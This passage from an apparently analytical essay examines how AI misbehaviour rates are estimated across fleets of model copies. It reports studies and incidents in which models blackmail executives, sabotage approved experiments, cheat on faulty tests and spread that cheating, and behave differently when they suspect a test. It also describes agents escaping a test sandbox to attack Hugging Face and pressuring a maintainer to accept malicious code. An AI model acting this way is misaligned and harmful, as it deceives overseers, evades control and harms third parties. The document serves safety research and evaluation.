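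One of the researchers agreed with some of these points and replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. That is different from whether the mistakes within one transcript fit together. Hägele and colleagues have since revised their blog post to describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They still take their results as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. The results don't support this for rare misbehaviour, because the measure would be close to 1 whether the failures were accidents or the pursuit of a wrong goal.

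### What a benchmark score leaves uncertain

The same distinction between shared and separate variation matters when an assessor combines many test results into one score. Lin and colleagues ran six small open-weight models on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam that Hägele and colleagues also used. It has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Accuracy depended heavily on the subject. Gemma 2 9B, for example, got 39.0% of questions right in its worst subject and 95.3% in its best.

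The usual error bar, which treats the answers as independent, gives a margin of 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points around each model's score. Lin and colleagues instead gave each subject its own rate. They treated the subjects within each of four broad domains as exchangeable, so that de Finetti's theorem applies to the subjects, and fitted a beta distribution to each domain. The margins grew to between 3.3 and 5.3 points. Part of the increase comes from their use of cautious upper bounds in place of the usual approximation. Most of the rest arises because 57 subjects are a much smaller sample than 14,042 questions.

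The wider margin is right for someone who wants to know how the model would do on other subjects of the same general kind. Someone who only wants to save money by estimating the full MMLU score from some of its questions can ignore it, because the shared component cancels out, as it does when an assessor compares tested copies with the whole fleet. With 1,000 randomly chosen questions, the estimate is within 4.1 points of the full score with 95% confidence, whatever the mixing distribution. In the actual data, 95% of the errors were below about 2.9 points. With 5,000 questions, the guaranteed margin falls to 1.5 points.

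Both situations arise with fleets. A company that audits a random sample of last month's episodes to estimate how many went wrong that month is like someone who runs a random sample of MMLU questions to save money. If the company tests a model on 57 kinds of task and then sells it for a 58th, it needs the wider margin of error, and testing more episodes of the original 57 kinds will not remove the extra uncertainty.

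Lin and colleagues also checked their assumptions. They split each subject's questions into two random halves 500 times and tested whether subjects that were easy in one half were also easy in the other. The average correlations, calculated separately for each model and domain, ranged from 0.66 to 0.95, so the differences between subjects were stable. Strongly negative correlations would have been evidence against these assumptions, but positive ones do not prove exchangeability, as they acknowledge. Each model also answered each question only once, and an assessor would need repeated runs to separate a question's own difficulty from the luck of a single attempt.

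### Forecasting misbehaviour that tests have not found

A model may behave well in every test episode and still misbehave when millions of people use it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that risk from a small test. It starts from a query's elicitation probability, the probability that a single sampled answer shows a specified behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly look harmless if the assessor runs it once. The assessor can discover the risk by running the query many times or, if the behaviour is a particular piece of text, by reading the probability of that text directly from the model.

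Suppose a deployed model answers n queries once each, and their elicitation probabilities are p₁, …, pₙ. The chance of at least one bad answer is

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

where ∏ multiplies over all the queries. We can multiply because the copies draw their answers independently once the weights and the queries are fixed. If the queries are themselves independent draws from one distribution, with an average elicitation probability of θ, then averaging over the possible queries turns the formula into 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ. This is the chance of at least one case in a fleet with a known shared propensity.

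The same total risk can come from a few dangerous queries or from many slightly dangerous ones. A single query with an elicitation probability of 30% gives a 30% chance of a bad answer, while 100,000 queries with probabilities of 1 in 100,000 each give a 63% chance of at least one. Jones and colleagues found cases where the overall risk was high although every individual elicitation probability was low.

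An assessor could simply average the elicitation probabilities in the test set, but that would miss dangerous queries too rare to appear in it. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate from the worst queries they have. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. They found that Q(n) often rises with n according to the rule

−log Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

where C and k are constants. For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 and the worst in 1,000 has one of 1 in 1,000. In base 10, −log Q has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. The rule says that it falls by the same factor with every further tenfold increase. It would therefore be 2.25 for 10,000 queries, which means an elicitation probability of about 1 in 178, and about 1.69 for 100,000 queries, or 1 in 49.

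Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives the reason to expect such a rule. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three standard patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). If the assumption holds, the highest scores fall close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

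To check their forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 queries designed to extract instructions from a model for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They took test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, from before their training as assistants. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes, 72% were. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, and they occurred 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

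These results are impressive given how little data went into each forecast, but a factor of ten is a wide margin, and the worst query matters less for a fleet than the chance of at least one bad answer. Forecasts of that chance from 1,000 queries missed by a factor of about 20 on average. In most of these experiments, the "bad answer" was one particular sentence, which is easy to check for but rarer than harmful instructions in general. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers repeatedly and looked for revealing keywords. Its forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

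Jones and colleagues also tried the method on misaligned choices. They wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various jobs and personalities, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. An ordinary job description can therefore change how likely a model is to choose the misaligned answer, at least on multiple-choice questions.

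All these forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. In the experiments, each test set and each "deployment" set came from the same pool of queries, so this assumption held by construction and the copies were exchangeable before anyone made a forecast. Jones and colleagues say that they did not study shifts between testing and deployment, and note that attackers may adapt to the model and users may put it to new uses.

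Even without a shift, the extrapolation can fail if the dangerous queries differ in kind from the rest. Suppose one query in 10,000 makes the model misbehave half the time. A random test set of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of these, and in that case its ten highest scores would not reflect them. Among 100,000 deployed copies, there would be about ten such queries and five cases of misbehaviour.

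### Trigger topics

Researchers have built models with triggers of this sort. A model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without telling the user, may begin to misbehave in unrelated ways, for instance by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three remedies that seemed to remove it and found that each could leave it in place in certain contexts.

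In one experiment they mixed bad data with good, training GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which fish dishes always contained a poisonous ingredient and other dishes never did. They then asked eight general questions unrelated to recipes, along with versions of the same questions that mentioned fish or the sea, and sampled 100 answers to each. GPT-4o trained on 20% poisonous recipes never gave a misaligned answer to the ordinary questions. It gave one 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. The model did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness, so neither that test nor the ordinary questions would have revealed the problem.

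The effect was larger with insecure code. After training on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When the system prompt asked for answers in a template that looked like Python code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers to the same questions were misaligned, as were 31.2% of GPT-4.1's. Training the models on up to 10,000 examples of good conversation after the insecure code did not remove the effect. The effect also remained after inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts present the bad behaviour as acceptable so that the model does not generalise from it. Even system prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt but had the opposite meaning could then set off the misbehaviour.

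Suppose 1% of a fleet's conversations mention the sea, and the model misbehaves in 4.3% of those and in no others. The fleet's average rate is 0.043%, so a million conversations would contain about 430 cases. A test set without sea topics would find none, however many times the assessor ran it. A random sample of 1,000 real conversations would have a 35% chance of including at least one. If the trigger is a system prompt, it could affect every copy behind a product at once, so that all the copies in a coding product have a propensity to misbehave of around 20% while the chat copies stay near zero.

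These models are artificial, because the researchers chose the bad data and knew where to look for the trigger. But similar behavior could arise by accident, since developers mix training data from many sources and some of it is bad. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, one of the researchers, gave a milder example from an unmodified model. When users asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, it gave lower estimates if they said they might invest in Anthropic, but not if they mentioned Google or OpenAI.

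### Threats, goals and company emails

Context can move a model's propensity from about zero to nearly one. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several companies by putting them in charge of email at fictional firms. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it with a model that had opposite goals, and that the executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of their runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and GPT-4o in 15%. The models did not resort to blackmail when the emails contained neither a threat to them nor a conflict with their goals.

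In 100 runs with the same prompt, copies of Claude Opus 4 came close to matching the all-or-nothing assumption. Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed anyone under the standard prompt, but a small addition to the prompt raised its blackmail rate to 12%.

Anthropic designed the scenarios so that blackmail looked like the only way for the model to reach its goal, and it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments at the time. The 96% rate is therefore the propensity in a context that few deployed copies are likely to meet. To calculate a fleet's propensity from this rate, an assessor would need to know how often such contexts occur, which the experiment was not meant to measure.

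In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up study, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models for other failures. They report that Anthropic has made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. In one of the new scenarios, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that its team has approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 and openly in eight. Kimi K2.6 acted secretly once, and the ten other models never did. A model with no cases in 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as about 16% in that scenario.

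Copies of the same model could also go wrong in opposite directions. In a scenario about a founder who was hiding a payment to himself, one copy of GPT-5.5 helped him mislead investors and removed the payment from a spreadsheet. Another refused to send the misleading notice. A third sent it, then found stronger evidence, passed facts from the founder's laptop to a lawyer and warned the investors after he told it to stop. An AI auditor directed each simulated deployment, so the runs differed in more than GPT-5.5's random sampling. An assessor who scored only whether the model helped with fraud would have missed the third copy's unauthorised actions, or might even have counted them as good behaviour.

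Lynch and colleagues warn against reading their rates as deployment rates, or even as a ranking of models. They searched for scenarios that produced failures, and they adjusted the one about the disputed experiment mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model might have a low rate in that scenario only because they didn't adjust it against that model.

### When a model recognises a test

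In the 2025 study, Anthropic also asked Claude to decide before acting whether it was in a test or a real deployment. Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. This is weaker evidence that the belief affects behaviour than an experiment that assigned the belief at random would give, because the same chain of reasoning produced both the statement and the action. But if the pattern is general, tests will underestimate the misbehaviour of deployed copies whenever copies under test are more likely than deployed copies to think they are in a test.

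Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 in 10,000 episodes that it classifies as tests and 1 in 100 that it classifies as real. If it classifies 90% of its test episodes as tests, the assessor will measure a misbehavior rate of about 0.11%. If it classifies only 5% of its deployment episodes as tests, the rate in deployment will be about 0.95%, almost nine times as high.

Clean tests are also less reassuring when a model can recognise tests. Suppose an assessor sees a 10% chance that a model misbehaves in 1% of the episodes it believes are real and never in those it believes are tests, and otherwise expects no misbehaviour. If the model cannot recognise tests, 1,000 clean ones reduce that probability to about 5 in a million. If it recognises 99% of them, only about ten of the 1,000 tests could have revealed anything, and the probability falls only to about 9%. If it recognises every test, the assessor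 learns nothing from clean results, however many there are.

An assessor might correct for this by reading the transcripts and using only the runs in which the model did not mention a test. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples this way but consider it far from enough, since a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Their results also cast doubt on the idea that models behave better when they recognise a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which secretly sabotaged the experiment most often, also wrote most often that the scenario might be an evaluation, in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to mean much. A model might misbehave more if it takes a scenario for a game, so an assessor cannot assume that test results always underestimate misbehaviour.

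## Experiments that run several copies together

In the experiments so far, copies worked separately, but deployed copies often share tasks, files and messages, and one copy may check another's work. Software engineers studied a similar arrangement, called N-version programming, decades before language models existed. Several people write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions on each input, and the majority answer wins. If the versions fail independently, a wrong majority should be extremely rare.

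### Programs written separately

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why engineers should not expect independence. Suppose a large population of programmers could have written the program, and let θ(x) be the proportion of them whose version would fail on input x. If we pick two programmers at random, both versions fail on x with probability θ(x)², so the versions fail independently on any given input. But some inputs are harder than others. If X is a random input and p is the average of θ(X), then

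P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = p² + Var(θ(X))

The versions fail independently over random inputs only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the effect of unequal difficulty with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

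The discrepancy can be much larger for rare failures. In one of their examples, about 99% of inputs cause no version to fail, and each of the others causes between 1% and 10% of versions to fail. The average failure rate is about 2 in 10,000, so two independent versions would fail together about 4 times in 100 million. The actual rate is about 6 in a million, roughly 145 times as high. It takes 17 versions to get the chance of a wrong majority below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough under independence. On any input where more than half of the population would fail, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely.

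This formula has the same form as the one for the covariance between copies, but the variance has a different source. In de Finetti's theorem, θ varies because the assessor doesn't know the model's propensity. Here θ(x) varies from task to task, and would do so even if the assessor knew the weights perfectly. This variation correlates the copies' failures only if they share a task, not if each copy draws its own task at random.

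Knight and Leveson reported the best-known experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and then all 27 faced the same million random cases. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the cases. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those cases eight programs failed at once. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

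Some students had made the same mistakes. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do, but more than one student forgot one of the two possibilities. As a result, one program failed on 231 cases, and another failed on 37 of those same cases. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

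The result also holds when AI agents write the programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to coding agents built on 23 different models, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 tests. On a million random cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Many of these joint failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three, but the majority vote would have averaged about 0.3 failures if the programs had failed independently.

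Most pairs of programs in that experiment came from different models, so shared weights cannot explain all the joint failures, though they do seem to make them more common. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems and simulated votes among them. Five-way voting raised the share of problems solved from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement that independence would have allowed. When all the solutions came from one model, the figure fell below 30%. Their calculation of what independence would allow treats all the tests for a problem as equally hard, so some of the shortfall comes from the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described.

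Experiments cannot check whether very rare failures are independent. Butler and Finelli argue this for safety-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, and the arithmetic is similar for AI misbehaviour. If two copies each misbehave in one episode in 1,000, independence implies that both misbehave in one paired run in a million. Testing this would take many millions of paired runs, and the copies might still behave differently in deployment.

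### Two copies on the same mission

The two-agent experiment in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* shows in more detail how copies of one model fail together. The first agent, Mistral Small 24B, passed its work to a second agent, which was another copy of the same model, a smaller model from the same company, or a model from another company. The researchers fixed their hypotheses in advance and ran 18,000 missions, 6,000 with each pairing. The missions were small retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, and ordinary code scored them.

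| Second agent | First agent failed | Second agent failed | Both failed | Both failed, as a share of missions where either did | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Smaller model, same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Model from another company | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 79.4% | 107 |

The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. It would be 1 if the agents failed independently.

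Using a different model for the second agent weakened the association substantially. Changing the company as well made no reliable difference, because the gap between 131 and 107 was within the margin of error. The other measure, the share of failed missions on which both agents failed, is misleading here because the smaller model failed so often by itself. It made the pair from different companies look more alike than the pair from the same company. The experiment doesn't show that the choice of company never matters, because the researchers tried only one substitute from each company, and the substitutes may have differed from Mistral Small in ability as well as in weights.

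The agents could have failed together because they shared the same weights, because some missions were hard for any model, or because the second agent built on the first agent's bad work. The handoff clearly mattered. In a smaller set of 1,901 missions, Grok 4.5 went first and Mistral Small second. Grok failed on only 33 missions, and Mistral Small failed on all of those. But Mistral Small's overall failure rate was 5.9%, compared with 37.2% when it received work from another copy of itself.

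Handoffs cannot be the whole explanation. In another setup, two agents received the same mission separately and never saw each other's work. When they ran models from different companies, the odds ratio was about 18. Since they shared neither weights nor handoffs, this presumably reflects missions that both models found hard. When both agents ran the same model, the odds ratio was roughly 150. Sharing a model therefore adds a lot, although, as before, the substitute may have been less able as well as different.

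For copies of a single model, it makes little sense to separate shared weights from shared hard tasks. If two models fail mission x with probabilities θ₁(x) and θ₂(x), and nothing passes between them, then

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁(X), θ₂(X))

where p₁ and p₂ are their average failure rates. Different models find some of the same missions hard, so the covariance is usually positive. When both agents run the same model with the same instructions, θ₁ and θ₂ are the same function and the covariance becomes Var(θ(X)). The weights determine which missions are hard, and the shared mission exposes both copies to the same difficulty.

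None of this tests whether the copies are independent once we know the mission, because each mission ran only once. Suppose the model always fails half of the missions and never fails the others, and each copy makes its own random draws. Or suppose the model has a 50% chance of failing each mission, but something, such as an accidentally shared seed, makes the two copies fail or succeed together. If each mission runs once, in either case both copies fail on about half of the missions and both succeed on the rest. Running one mission 100 times would distinguish the two cases, because the result would be the same every time in the first and would vary in the second.

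If the copies were independent given the mission, the figures would mean that the model almost always fails some missions and almost never fails the rest. This is plausible because the researchers ran the models at a temperature of 0.2, which leaves little randomness in their outputs. At a higher temperature the copies might agree less.

### Copies that make the same choice

Copies can also act alike when there is no right answer. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started work on a computer game at the same moment. Each had to name a branch, a separate line of work in the project's code, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked agents to write short stories on any subject, several in separate runs used the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". More than half of another group, asked to create something impressive,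 built either ray tracers (programs that simulate light to draw pictures) or compilers that can compile themselves.

This agreement is not strong evidence against independence. Suppose the model gives that branch name a probability of 60% in that context. Thirty copies that never communicate would then choose it 18 times on average, and between 13 and 23 times in most groups. Thirty people would probably choose more varied names because each person has different habits, whereas the copies all draw independently from one distribution that puts most of its probability on a few names.

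A single group of 30 copies cannot provide evidence against conditional independence, so an assessor would have to repeat the whole experiment with new groups. If the number choosing the most popular name stayed close to 18 in every group, independent draws would explain it. If some groups were nearly unanimous and others hardly used the name at all, something besides the weights and the starting context must have linked the copies within a group, such as an early branch that the others saw.

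Independent copies can still cause a collective failure if they all have the same habit. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a slot up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more, because their contexts will differ and they won't all be Claude, but it still expects them to behave more alike than people would.

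In some experiments the copies affected one another. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but everyone loses if all defect. The agents could send messages, and they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their total reward. The timing depends on the history of the game, which the players created together. Given that history, the copies may well choose independently in each round, with the model giving defection a probability close to 1, but nobody could work out the history from how one copy behaves alone.

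Copies can influence each other without a private channel. In a pricing game, three to eight agents sold the same goods, which they bought at the same wholesale price. When they could send private messages, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

Copies with identical weights can come into conflict. Anthropic gave three copies of one model access to the same server and told each to translate the server's software into a different programming language, without mentioning the others. The copies soon concluded that somebody was deliberately obstructing them. They stopped each other's programs, disabled each other's accounts and disguised their own code as another copy's. Across 120 runs per model, 98% of the runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce,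 but most of those with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one copy locking the others out or with no settlement.

### Shortcuts that spread

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that misbehaviour can pass between copies. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is marked. Vaid gave coding agents problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. An agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. The instructions forbade writing code aimed at that particular test, which Vaid counted as cheating. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

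When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of four or 16. In each round, they could read their teammates' submissions from the previous round and see whether each had been accepted. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Some of that difference may come from the problems. A problem that tempts one agent to cheat probably tempts its teammates as well, so records with cheats in them would tend to come from more tempting problems. Other experiments avoid this confound by planting the cheat, which can separate influence from a shared propensity, like adding a red ball to Pólya's urn by hand. When Vaid planted one accepted cheat, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 96% of the time instead of 44%. The planted cheat also raised GPT-4.1's rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5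 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Luna's starting rate of cheating in teams was 44%, compared with 7% when it worked alone. Vaid traced the higher rate mainly to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 agents did. So part of the difference between solo and team behaviour came from the instructions rather than the presence of other copies.

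Labelling a cheat as rejected did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then read the record cheated. They could still see from the rejected code how to pass the faulty test. A warning from an honest teammate worked well until the record showed a cheat as accepted. Once it did, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

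Contagion raises the average rate of misbehaviour, whereas a shared propensity only changes how a given average is spread across possible fleets. Suppose 16 copies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of misbehaving alone. There is about a 1.6% chance that at least one does so in the first round. If 94% of the copies then imitate it, the average rate in the second round is about 1.6%, which is 16 times the rate measured in solo tests. This assumes that rare, serious misbehaviour spreads as easily as a coding shortcut, which nobody has shown.

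Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw only its six neighbours' previous submissions, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code that failed the faulty test. On the first of two problems, the share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%.

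The planted cheater cannot account for all of the 11% cheating rate in the first round, because its six neighbours made up at most about 3% of the 191 agents who could be influenced. Seeing honest code fail also seems to encourage cheating. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none cheated when the record was empty. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so whether a shortcut spreads evidently depends on the task. A single spread rate for a whole fleet would therefore be misleading.

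Agents can carry the habit to a new task, but mostly within the same conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on the next, even though its record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new copy therefore removed most of the effect, although notes that described the shortcut more explicitly might have preserved it.

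### Effects that depend on the size of the group

The number of copies can also change the result. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which two agents, picked at random from a group, each choose one of two words. They gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. The group usually comes to agree on one word, although no agent has been asked to make that happen.

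Running thousands of language models through thousands of meetings would take a lot of computation, so Flint and colleagues measured the probability that a model would choose each word after every possible memory, and used those probabilities to simulate the agents. They checked that the simulations matched direct runs of the models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B.

Groups sometimes amplified single agents' preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes developed one when single agents had none. Llama agents choosing between "straight" and "gay" preferred "straight" individually, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". GPT-4o agents were neutral between "White" and "African" on their own, but their groups settled on "African" 59.9% of the time with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with 100 and practically always with 1,000. The group size at which the result became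 certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

In a small group, a few lucky early matches can settle the outcome. In a very large group the luck averages out, and the result depends only on how the model responds to its memories. If xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j, the shares follow

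dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

The first term counts the agents that leave memory k, and the second counts those that arrive at it. No randomness remains in this equation, so a group that starts with empty memories always ends the same way. For most pairs of words, the group ends up agreeing on one particular word.

These agents are exchangeable at every group size, since they start out identical and meet at random, but they are not extendible. A particular GPT-4o agent has about a 60% chance of ending up with "African" in a group of three and a 72% chance in a group of ten, so a group of three cannot be treated as the first three agents of a group of ten. An assessor could describe each size separately as a mixture (for three agents, a 60% chance that all choose "African" and a 40% chance that none does), but the mixing distribution would change with every agent added. Measurements on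 a small pilot fleet would therefore be a poor guide to a large one.

Choosing a word in a simple game is very different from misbehaving, and the models are old by 2026 standards. Flint and colleagues also assume that any agent can meet any other. Still, it would be risky to assume that collusion or deception is free of such effects until somebody has tested it at several group sizes.

### Which assumption each result breaks

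Solo tests measure the propensity of a copy working alone in a given starting context. Experiments that run several copies together differ in whether the copies remain exchangeable and whether they remain independent given their solo propensity.

| Situation | Exchangeable? | Independent given the solo propensity? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies choose a name without seeing each other's choices | Yes | Yes |
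| Two copies of one model attempt the same mission separately | Yes | Yes, given the propensity for that mission, but not given the average over missions |
| One copy hands its work to the next | No, if the assessor knows the order | No |
| Teammates read a common record | Yes within a round, no between rounds | No |
| Agents in a network see only their neighbours | No, if the assessor knows who is connected | No |
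| Agents meet at random and remember | Yes | No |

The first two answers in the last column assume that each copy makes its own random draws, but these experiments did not test that assumption. In the second row, exchangeability holds for the pair but can fail for a larger fleet. If copies 1 and 2 work on one mission and copy 3 on another, copies 1 and 2 are more likely to fail together than copies 1 and 3.

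In Vaid's teams, the copies' choices could again be independent given the record, as they are given the weights in the simplest fleet. Teammates who open the same record in the same round each choose separately whether to cheat, and they do so at a rate near 94% if the record contains an accepted cheat and near 4% if it doesn't. But the copies write the record themselves, so an assessor cannot know its contents before the fleet runs.

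If Anthropic had assigned the programming languages at random, the three copies that fought over one server would be exchangeable to an assessor who didn't know which copy had which language. But once one copy has locked the others out, they can no longer do the same to it. If the assessor counts only successful lockouts as misbehaviour, at most one of the three copies can misbehave in such a run, so their misbehaviour can't be independent given a shared propensity.

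## Incidents and company risk reports

A researcher who wants to know whether copies influence one another can plant a bad example and watch what happens. After a real incident, an assessor has to infer from the transcripts whether the copies misbehaved separately, responded to something they all received, or influenced one another. To calculate the rate of misbehavior, the assessor also needs to know how many copies in the same situation behaved well, but accounts of incidents often leave this number out.

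### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI released a 37-page account in August, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research released a 91-page analysis the same day. Three investigators from the two groups spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and METR took no payment for the work (METR, 2026). They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and left out earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Redwood Research (2026) adds that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the analysis notes it.

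The investigators found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, though people had previously thought that one or two had. They also found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI accepted the figure of roughly 700 attackers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

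These counts do not determine the agents' propensity to attack, because the rate depends on which agents are included. If every attacker used the board, 58% of its users attacked, but if 100,000 agents took the same test that week, 0.7% of them did. The agents may not have been copies of a single model, since descriptions of the incident refer to "models" in the plural.

Some evidence suggests that the agents influenced one another. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026, for the Cooperative AI Foundation) describes an agent whose written reasoning gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue. Agents also used techniques that others had posted, so the board changed what they could do as well as what they were willing to do. Anderson knows of no agent that tried to report or stop the attack.

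But the agents that found the board were not a random sample. Anderson thinks an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Suppose 10,000 agents took the test, the 1,200 most inclined to cheat found the board, and 700 of those attacked. The attack rate would be 58% among agents that read the board and zero among the rest, even if reading it had no effect. Vaid avoided this problem in experiments by planting the bad example, which nobody did here.

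OpenAI cleared the original board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set up another. If the first board's messages had been the only cause, clearing them should have prevented this. The new board suggests that the model and the task kept leading agents to look for one another, although agents that remembered the first board may have helped to rebuild it.

Influence and a shared cause can also work together. OpenAI believes it made its agents more deferential to other agents by training them to work as subordinates under a coordinating agent. If so, the tendency to follow peers was in the weights, and every copy had it before any messages were sent. Testing copies alone would have measured their tendency to cheat but not to follow each other. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models with reduced refusals on cybersecurity tasks, so the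 incident is poor evidence about how often its ordinary products would do this.

### Test runs that were not separate

The day before OpenAI first publicly described its agents' message board, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that during cybersecurity testing Claude Mythos 5 had pressured the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. Anderson reports that copies in different test runs also coordinated through public code repositories, and that some used accounts other agents had created.

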